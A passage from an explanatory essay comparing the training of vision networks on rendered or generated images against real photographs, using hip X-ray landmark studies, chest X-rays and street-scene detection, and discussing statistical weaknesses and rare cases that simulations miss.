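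They used five of the bodies to train networks to find 14 landmarks, such as the centre of the ball of the hip joint, and tested the networks on real X-rays of the sixth. The simulators ranged from naive to realistic, depending on how much of the physics they included. The table gives the average landmark error in millimetres for two strengths of random variation in the training images.

| Training images | Regular variation | Strong variation |
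|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 6.90 | 6.46 |
| Realistic renders | 7.59 | 6.44 |
| Simpler renders | 6.83 | 7.18 |
| Naive renders | 8.23 | 10.50 |
| 10,000 realistic renders from 20 other CT scans | 5.71 | 5.95 |

With strong variation, training on realistic renders gave almost exactly the same error as training on real X-rays. Gao and colleagues conclude that realistic simulation consistently beat simpler simulation, but with regular variation the simpler renders did better. Realism was useful in combination with strong variation. Adding renders of other bodies then reduced the error below that for real X-rays, although the improvement in landmark error was not statistically significant.

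This is good evidence that appearance need not be an obstacle for hip X-rays, but the matching numbers are weaker evidence of parity than they appear. The reported 95% intervals, about ±0.3 mm, are as narrow as some 2,900 independent measurements would give, but the measurements are not independent because all the landmarks came from six bodies. The averages also include only landmarks that the network located with high confidence, so they may cover different landmarks for different training sets.

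In another of the paper's tasks, outlining signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, training on renders gave 85.0% accuracy and training on real images gave 94.0%. The CT scans came from different patients than the real X-rays, and different doctors had drawn the outlines. Gao and colleagues think this inconsistency may explain the lower accuracy, but without matched images they can't separate its effect from that of a fault in the renders.

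*2D Versus 3D Diffusion for In Silico Training* (Rapuri, Ko and colleagues, 2026) extended the hip experiment to generated images. A diffusion model produced an X-ray for each of the 366 views from outlines of the bones. On only the most confident predictions, the model trained on these images had an average error of 4.40 mm, against 4.89 mm for the model trained on real X-rays. But the reported intervals imply that the first average comes from roughly 50 landmarks and the second from roughly 600. When less confident predictions were included, the error was 25.4 mm with generated images and 18.9 mm with real X-rays.

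Information about the test body may also have leaked into the training data. The generator that made the images of each body had trained on real X-rays of the other five. By this description, every generated image used to train the landmark detector came from a generator that had trained on real X-rays of the test body.

Among studies of ordinary photographs, Lim and colleagues' work on street scenes comes closest to the design. One of their detectors scored 37.6 mAP after training on photographs from two districts, 6.9 after training on twins of the same scenes, and 33.9 after training on twins that a generator had restyled to look real. The restyled images kept the twins' layout and recovered 27 of the 31 lost points, so layout errors probably explain little of the loss. But the generator had trained on photographs of those districts, so the result doesn't show that a renderer could have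 recovered those points without the photographs.

They also included photographs from other districts, and whether these did better than local synthetic images depended on the detector. With DETR3D, the photographs from elsewhere gave 40.0 mAP, compared with 45.5 for the synthetic images and 48.8 for local photographs. With PETR, the photographs from elsewhere did slightly better than the synthetic images, by 50.6 to 49.1.

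For generated images, the data for a larger comparison already exist. Odunlami and colleagues trained their 90 network designs only on generated copies of ImageNet photographs. Training the same designs on the original photographs would show how much performance is lost by using generated images with roughly the same content. However, the task is narrow, with only eight classes of big cats and bears, and the content would still differ somewhat because a caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows.

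Other paired collections, such as the driving frames in *RenderBench*, are too small to train on, but they could be used to test whether a detector responds to a rendered car as it does to the real one. No existing collection seems to include photographs of scenes built to a program's instructions, so the experimenters would have to build and photograph those scenes themselves.

### What twins cannot test

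A twin copies something in a photograph, so it can't show whether a program would have produced that thing without the photograph. Comparing renders of invented scenes with photographs tests this, but only for things common enough to appear in the test. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 shows an object in a state that nobody modelled, such as a glass jug shattering. A test would need about 30,000 random photographs to have a 95% chance of including one. A model could fail on every such picture and lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, far less than a one-point margin.

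For a robot in a kitchen, those rare pictures may matter more than the rest. A separate test set of rare cases, with its own margin, would help, but people can collect only the kinds they have thought of or happened to see. Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that some real variation may be impossible to predict and therefore to model. Training on real photographs doesn't remove this problem either, because a random set of 10,000 would contain, on average, only one of these rare pictures.
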